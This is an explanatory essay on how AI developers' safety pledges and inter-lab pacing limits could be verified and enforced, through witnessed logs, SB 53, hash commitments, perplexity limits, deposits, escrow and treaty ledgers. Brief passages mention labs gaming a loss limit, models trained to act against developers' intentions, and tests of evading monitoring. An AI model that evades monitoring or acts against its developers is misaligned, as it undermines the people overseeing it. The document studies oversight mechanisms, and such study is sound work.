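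The early versions of the RSP had more conditions that a program could check. Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which any calendar program could have detected. Anthropic argues that the delay improved the tests, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. It also admits that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which is probably a more serious shortcoming and one that a calendar program would have missed.

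If nobody can change the rule and T goes out of business or loses its signing key, the developer can never satisfy the condition, even with an excellent report from somebody else. The program therefore needs a procedure for amending the rule, but whoever controls that procedure can weaken the pledge.

### Secret alteration and permitted revision

A developer might change "before" to "within a month of" in a pledge on its website and claim that the pledge had always read that way. A log with outside witnesses would expose this secret alteration. If the developer instead publishes a new version with a date and an explanation, it is using a right it reserved. The log would then store both versions, so readers would know which promise the developer had abandoned, but it would not make the developer keep the old one.

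Anthropic has made its revisions openly. Its website links to earlier versions of the RSP and, for four revisions, offers a copy with the changes marked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does the same for the company's goals. One goal was for Anthropic to find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays for finding them. The archive gives the original wording from February 19, 2026, the target date of January 1, 2027, and the completion date of October 6. Readers can see what Anthropic promised, although the company itself judged that it had succeeded.

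An immutable record would close a few small gaps in this archive. In the RSP, Anthropic commits to keeping past roadmaps available, but for the policy itself it commits only to keeping the current version on its website. The company's summaries of changes are also not always complete. Its web page describes two updates in version 3.1 and mentions smaller edits, while the changelog describes three updates, including one to how the company uses employees' feedback on its risk reports. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to hide this, and the marked-up copy is public.

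Public copies can also settle disagreements about the accord's wording. Mascellino reports that companies should ensure their models do not hack systems "in unintended ways". Duball quotes the phrase as "in intended ways", which nearly reverses the meaning and is almost certainly a slip. Trump posted the full text on social media, so anyone can check the wording without a blockchain.

Outsiders lack time to object before a revision takes effect. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy on or before the effective date, so it could weaken a promise and use the weaker wording the same day. Version 2.2, which removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard, took effect on May 14, 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. If the policy had required 90 days' notice, the company would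 have had to meet the stricter wording, delay the release or openly break its own rule.

A log could support such a notice period, because its witnesses would establish when the 90 days began. But useful corrections would have to wait too, unless somebody decided which changes weakened the policy. Another option is to require an outsider's consent to changes. Anthropic's board currently approves changes and only has to consult the trustees.

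### What the law already covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can revise the framework, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

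The law is in force, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that the state is still working out details such as how specific the frameworks should be. It adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The paper generally supports the approach. One of its thirteen authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI.

Unlike the accord or a blockchain, SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own promise for as long as the promise is in force. But the company can weaken its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days after the change. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document, so a change to the RSP does not necessarily trigger the duty to justify it.

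The law also defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview of M for twenty paying customers would probably count, but use by the developer's own staff would not. A company could use this definition in its pledge, but the pledge would then not cover internal use, which worries many safety researchers.

Securities law covers what companies tell investors. Duball reports that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its first public share sale. Investors who buy shares in such a sale can sue over a material falsehood in the registration documents without proving that the company lied on purpose. To sue over later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

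However, a company can change its plans without having made a false statement. If it sincerely tells investors in January that it will not release M untested, and openly changes its policy in June, the January statement was true at the time. Investors can also recover only their own losses, and a broken safety promise might endanger the public while barely moving the share price.

| What the company does | Witnessed log | SB 53 | Securities law |
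|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly edits an old pledge | Exposes the edit | Forbids false statements about compliance | Applies if the edit misleads investors |
| Openly weakens a pledge | Keeps both versions | Requires publication and a justification, if the pledge is in the legal framework | Usually allows it |
| Breaks a pledge that still stands | Preserves the wording as evidence | Allows a penalty, if the pledge is in the legal framework | Applies if the company told investors that it was complying |

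### Sealed thresholds and test results

A log is more useful when part of the pledge has to stay secret, because there is then no public text to compare. Suppose a developer promises not to release M if it can complete too many of 100 tasks that would help someone to make a biological weapon. Publishing the tasks would be dangerous, and the developer may not want to publish the limit either, because competitors would read it as an estimate of M's abilities. The developer and T could proceed as follows:

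1. Before any testing, they write down the tasks, the scoring method and a limit of 20.
2. They log a hash commitment to this document. Both keep the document and the secret random value, so the developer cannot later claim to have lost them.
3. T runs the test and logs a commitment to the score before telling the developer what it is.
4. On a date fixed in advance, T opens both commitments to a regulator or an auditor.

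If M completes 23 tasks, the developer cannot pretend that the limit was always 25. It can still revise the limit to 25, and may have a good argument for doing so, but the log will show whether it made the change before or after T recorded the score. A regulator would have much more reason to question a change made afterwards.

This protects against a developer that changes the limit, but not against one that colludes with T. The two could run the test in private, see the score of 23 and only then log a limit of 25.

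Anthropic could use the same method for its redacted risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, refers to one model only as "Model 2". A logged hash of that model's weights would let the company prove years later which model it had assessed. A hash of the unredacted report would let a court check that it had received the original text. This would also support SB 53's requirement that developers keep redacted information for five years. The board and at least 200 employees have access to the full report, so forging it would already be risky, but few of them could testify in 2031 to its exact wording.

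None of these uses requires a blockchain if the developer and T can agree on a few outside witnesses for an ordinary log.

The log could also expose a developer that secretly hires three auditors and publishes only the most favorable report. Each auditor would log a hash of its contract before starting work, and outsiders could compare the number of contracts with the number of published reports. This would work only if auditors refused any job without a log entry, as browsers reject unlogged certificates, and an auditor that needs the developer's business may be reluctant to refuse.

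## A limit agreed between rival laboratories, backed by deposits

A developer that makes a public pledge can revise it alone, and competition gives it a reason to do so. Rival laboratories could instead make the pledge to one another, so that none could weaken it without the others' consent. *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, November 30, 2026) proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved.

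*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. The lack of a stated penalty matters because the laboratories may all want a slower race, but none can risk slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A deposit that a laboratory loses if it breaks the limit might change their incentives.

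### Perplexity as the limit

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and so a lower loss, so the agreement would forbid models whose loss is below a certain figure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, arguing that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

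Laboratories can't directly compare their perplexity figures because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, so its perplexity is 4, although the models predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any limit. Dividing the total log loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but the laboratories would also have to use the same test text.

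Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measurements but sees three drawbacks in loss as a limit. One is that it reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

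| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the same effect in models that anyone can download. At constant perplexity, their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models. Ivanov is not sure that this holds for the leading laboratories, but if it does, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

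*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's other two objections. First, a laboratory could avoid the limit and give up almost nothing by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. Second, a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

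*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but to catch a subtler one the auditor would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. In some cases, it is unclear whether a laboratory is gaming the limit. For example, if it starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, their ordinary perplexity may rise for a good technical reason.

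Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would cover more of what matters but give the third party more to judge.

### A hypothetical agreement

None of these proposals includes a deposit. The following arrangement is an invented example of how laboratories A, B and C could back a limit with money:

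1. They agree on a minimum loss, a test text that only the auditors hold, and the safeguards a laboratory needs before it may go lower.
2. Each puts $2 billion into a smart contract.
3. Five auditing firms inspect all three laboratories every three months. Each firm has its own key for signing its findings.
4. If at least three firms sign a finding that B broke the limit, the smart contract sends B's deposit to a fund for safety research.
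5. B must then pay in another $2 billion or leave the agreement. When the agreement ends, the contract returns whatever deposits remain.

The auditors keep the test text secret because B could otherwise train its model to do badly on it. The forfeited money goes to a fund rather than to A and C, who would otherwise have a reason to bribe the auditors.

The smart contract can check that three signatures are valid, that they came from three different firms and that B's deposit is still there, but it cannot check whether B broke the limit. It processes a signed finding the same way whether the auditors did their work well, misread a log or took a bribe. A smart contract that depends on outside facts is only as reliable as whoever reports them, which is known as the oracle problem.

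OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch a joint standards body around the end of 2026, but they disagree on whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information.

### How large the deposit must be

Let G be what B gains by breaking the limit, p the probability that the auditors catch it, and D its deposit. If B keeps to the limit, it gains and loses nothing. If it breaks the limit, it gains G and has a probability p of losing D, so on average it ends up with G − pD. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

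p × D > G, or D > G / p

If B would gain $1 billion by breaking the limit and the auditors have a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit must be more than $2 billion to deter B. If the auditors catch only one breach in ten, the deposit must be more than $10 billion.

This assumes that B keeps its gain even when the auditors catch it. If the auditors act early enough to stop B from using the model, B gains only when it isn't caught, and the condition becomes p × D > (1 − p) × G. With the same figures, a deposit of just over $1 billion is enough, so faster audits can reduce the deposit needed.

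Honest laboratories also pay for this deterrent, because auditors make mistakes. If each round of audits has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a laboratory that has deposited $2 billion and kept its promise loses an average of $20 million per round. Over five years of quarterly audits, it has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and each would cost it the whole $2 billion.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent a little, because honesty no longer guarantees that B keeps its money. If q is the probability of a false alarm, breaking the limit has to cost B more than the risk it runs anyway:

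D > G / (p − q)

With q at 1%, the minimum deposit rises from $2 billion to $2.04 billion. If the auditors condemned honest and dishonest laboratories equally often, p would equal q and no deposit would deter anyone.

The least certain number is p, because the auditors can't count the breaches they miss. They may never notice a laboratory that trains its model on undeclared chips. If B thinks its chance of being caught is a quarter, a $2 billion deposit won't deter it, even if the true chance is a half.

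G may also grow while the agreement is in force. Larsen and colleagues point out that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. A laboratory that then broke the agreement could apply them all at once and move ahead quickly. If a year of unused discoveries doubled B's gain to $2 billion, its deposit would have to rise above $4 billion, just when B had the most reason to refuse to pay more.

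Locking up a $2 billion deposit also costs the laboratory $100 million a year at an interest rate of 5%, compared with an expected $80 million from false alarms in four audits. A bank could recover most of the interest by holding the deposit in government bonds. A smart contract can do something similar only by relying on further programs or institutions, any of which might fail.

### Five auditors instead of one

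Suppose that each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a breach by an honest laboratory. With a single auditor, the expected loss on a $2 billion deposit would be $200 million per audit. A majority of five errs only if at least three are wrong together. If their errors are independent, the probabilities are:

- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
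- all five wrong: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The total is 0.86%, which reduces the expected loss to about $17 million.

But the auditors' errors are unlikely to be independent. All five would get their logs from the same laboratory and probably use the same program to calculate the loss. They might also make the same mistake about an unclear case, such as a model trained to predict several tokens at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared fault misleads all of them, and that each makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total error rate to 10%. The majority is then wrong 5.1% of the time, six times as often as if their errors were independent, and the expected loss is about $103 million.

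More auditors of the same kind would barely help, since the shared fault accounts for nearly all of the 5.1%. Giving the auditors different evidence would be better. One could work from the training logs, another from power meters and a third from interviews with staff. Different evidence doesn't help, however, if a laboratory bribes three of the five auditors.

The laboratories could require signatures from four of the five auditors instead of three. If the auditors' errors are independent, this would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 0.86% to 0.046%, but more breaches would go unpunished. If each auditor recognises a real breach 70% of the time, at least three will recognise it in 84% of cases, but at least four will in only 53%. If a laboratory stood to gain $1 billion by cheating, the minimum deposit would therefore rise from about $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion.

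### An escrow agent and an arbitrator

The laboratories could instead pay their deposits to a bank under an ordinary escrow agreement. The auditors would report to a panel of arbitrators, who would hear B's defence and tell the bank whether to pay. This would be slower than a smart contract, but speed matters little in a dispute over $2 billion.

| Event | Smart contract that nobody can change | Bank and arbitrators |
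|---|---|---|
| The auditors discover an error after the payment | B gets its money back only if the recipient returns it | The arbitrators or a court can order the recipient to repay |
| A court forbids the payment | The program pays anyway if it receives three signatures | The bank waits |
| The wording of the limit turns out to be wrong | The program applies the wrong rule | The arbitrators can consider what the parties meant |
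| The holder of the deposits fails or turns dishonest | The deposits are safe unless the program has a fault | The parties may have to sue the bank |

Programmers can narrow some of these differences, for example by delaying each payment by 30 days and letting an appeals panel cancel it. But the laboratories would then have to trust the panel much as they would trust arbitrators, which would make the program less attractive to them.

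A court order is realistic because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic wants the US government to waive antitrust rules so that the laboratories can coordinate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". If a court declared the agreement illegal after the laboratories had paid in, a bank could return the deposits. A smart contract with no provision for this would keep punishing laboratories for breaking the agreement, although the court could still order the auditors to stop signing.

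The smart contract can also hold only tokens on the blockchain, not dollars. If the laboratories deposited ether, Ethereum's own currency, and its price halved, a $2 billion deterrent would become a $1 billion one. They could instead use tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars, but the issuers of the main dollar tokens can freeze them and have done so at the request of governments. The deposit would then depend on a third party that the laboratories had not chosen for its judgement.

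### What Ethereum reversed in 2016

The row about a dishonest bank is the best argument for the smart contract, and it includes an exception for faulty programs. The best-known example of such a fault is The DAO, the Ethereum program that lost about $50 million to an attacker in June 2016. It was an investment fund. An investor could take their share out, but the program sent the money before it reduced the investor's balance. The attacker exploited this:

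1. The attacker's program asked for its share.
2. The DAO sent the ether.
3. The arrival of the ether triggered the attacker's program, which immediately asked again.
4. The balance had not changed yet, so The DAO paid again.

The attacker repeated this until they had about 3.6 million ether. Every computer on the network executed the program correctly. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so the attacker could argue that the withdrawals were allowed.

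The DAO's rules kept the money in a separate account for about four weeks before anyone could spend it. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the ether to a contract that let the investors reclaim it. Most users adopted this version on July 20, 2016. Some refused on principle and continued the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, which does not include that transfer.

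The attacker's transactions are still in the old blocks on both chains, where anyone can read them. The rescue software changed who owned the ether from that point on. The record of past transactions was therefore immutable, even though most of the community made a determined effort to undo the theft's effects. A hash of a developer's promise recorded in May 2016 would still be there today. But the ledger did not make ownership of money immutable, since that changed when enough people agreed that it should.

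Laboratories could not count on a similar rescue for a deposit. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, and more than 500,000 ether became inaccessible. The owners asked for a software change to release the money, but the community did not adopt it. A laboratory that lost $2 billion to a mistaken audit would likewise have to persuade thousands of strangers to change Ethereum for its benefit, whereas an arbitrator would hear such a complaint as part of the job.

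A split would also duplicate the smart contract, so B would appear to have a deposit on each chain. If the deposit were in dollar tokens, only the one on the chain that the issuer recognised would be backed by dollars, because the issuer has only one set of dollars.

### American and Chinese parties

American laboratories can find a bank and arbitrators that they all accept, and private companies from the United States and China usually can too. These companies often send their disputes to arbitrators in places such as Singapore, and both countries belong to the 1958 New York Convention, under which national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The difficulty begins when the governments are the parties, or when either government might forbid its companies to comply.

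In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement, but each would verify compliance itself because neither would trust the other.

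Suppose the United States and China need a shared list of approved training runs, and neither will let the other, or any third country, maintain it. They could manage with signed documents. For each approval, both governments would sign the same text, which includes the hash of the previous approval, and each would keep a copy. If either government later altered an entry, the other could produce its own copy of the original, signed by both.

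A jointly run ledger with only two members would add little to this exchange. Neither government would accept a rule that let the other add entries alone, so both would have to approve every entry, and either could halt the ledger by refusing.

The case for a ledger gets stronger as more countries join. Twenty governments that exchanged documents in pairs would need 190 channels, and could easily disagree about which of two amendments came first. A permissioned ledger would give them all the same documents in the same order. No single government would host it, and the members could keep its contents from the public. If the coalition also held deposits, the ledger could prevent a member from pledging the same money twice.

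A jointly run ledger can stall when its members form blocs. Consensus protocols that can withstand lying members generally need more than two-thirds of the members to be honest. With ten members, up to three can lie, and an entry needs seven votes. If five follow Washington and five follow Beijing, neither bloc can forge an entry, but either can block one. This is tolerable for a list of approvals, because a government can publish a signed document itself if the others refuse to enter it. It is a serious weakness for deposits, because a guilty country's allies could stop the payment.

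A public blockchain would avoid the deadlock, because neither bloc controls who adds entries. Outsiders could also check the dates, and a government could still read the record after its rival had cut off all other contact. Publishing a single hash a day would cost almost nothing.

However, the governments would have to rely on a network whose operators they had not approved and could not hold accountable. China has banned cryptocurrency trading and mining since 2021, so it would be endorsing a system that it forbids its own citizens to use in the usual way. Deposits would be even harder to arrange, because the main dollar tokens come from companies that must obey American courts or that cooperate with American authorities, and China would hardly regard them as neutral. If the governments needed only the record, it would be simpler for each to print the latest hash in its official gazette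 every day, so that anyone could compare the two.

Whichever record they chose, the two sides would still have to check the actual training runs. They could do this by repeating part of a run, but they would need a data centre that both trusted. Scher and Thiergart doubt that building one in a neutral country would be enough, because either side might suspect that a supplier had hidden a weakness in the chips. Open-source processors are easier to inspect but far slower, and a solution could take years of joint work. A ledger is easier to share because each government can check the hashes on a computer it built itself.

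*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design meant to reduce the amount of hardware that both sides have to trust. Taps on a data centre's network capture the traffic going in and out, so that inspectors can check it later. Hashes of that traffic could go into any of the records above.

Rivals have also inspected each other without a shared host. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors confirmed, for example, how many warheads a deployed missile carried. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the treaty and suggests that similar visits could count chips. The New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia openly suspended its participation in 2023, so a record that neither side could alter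 would have made no difference.
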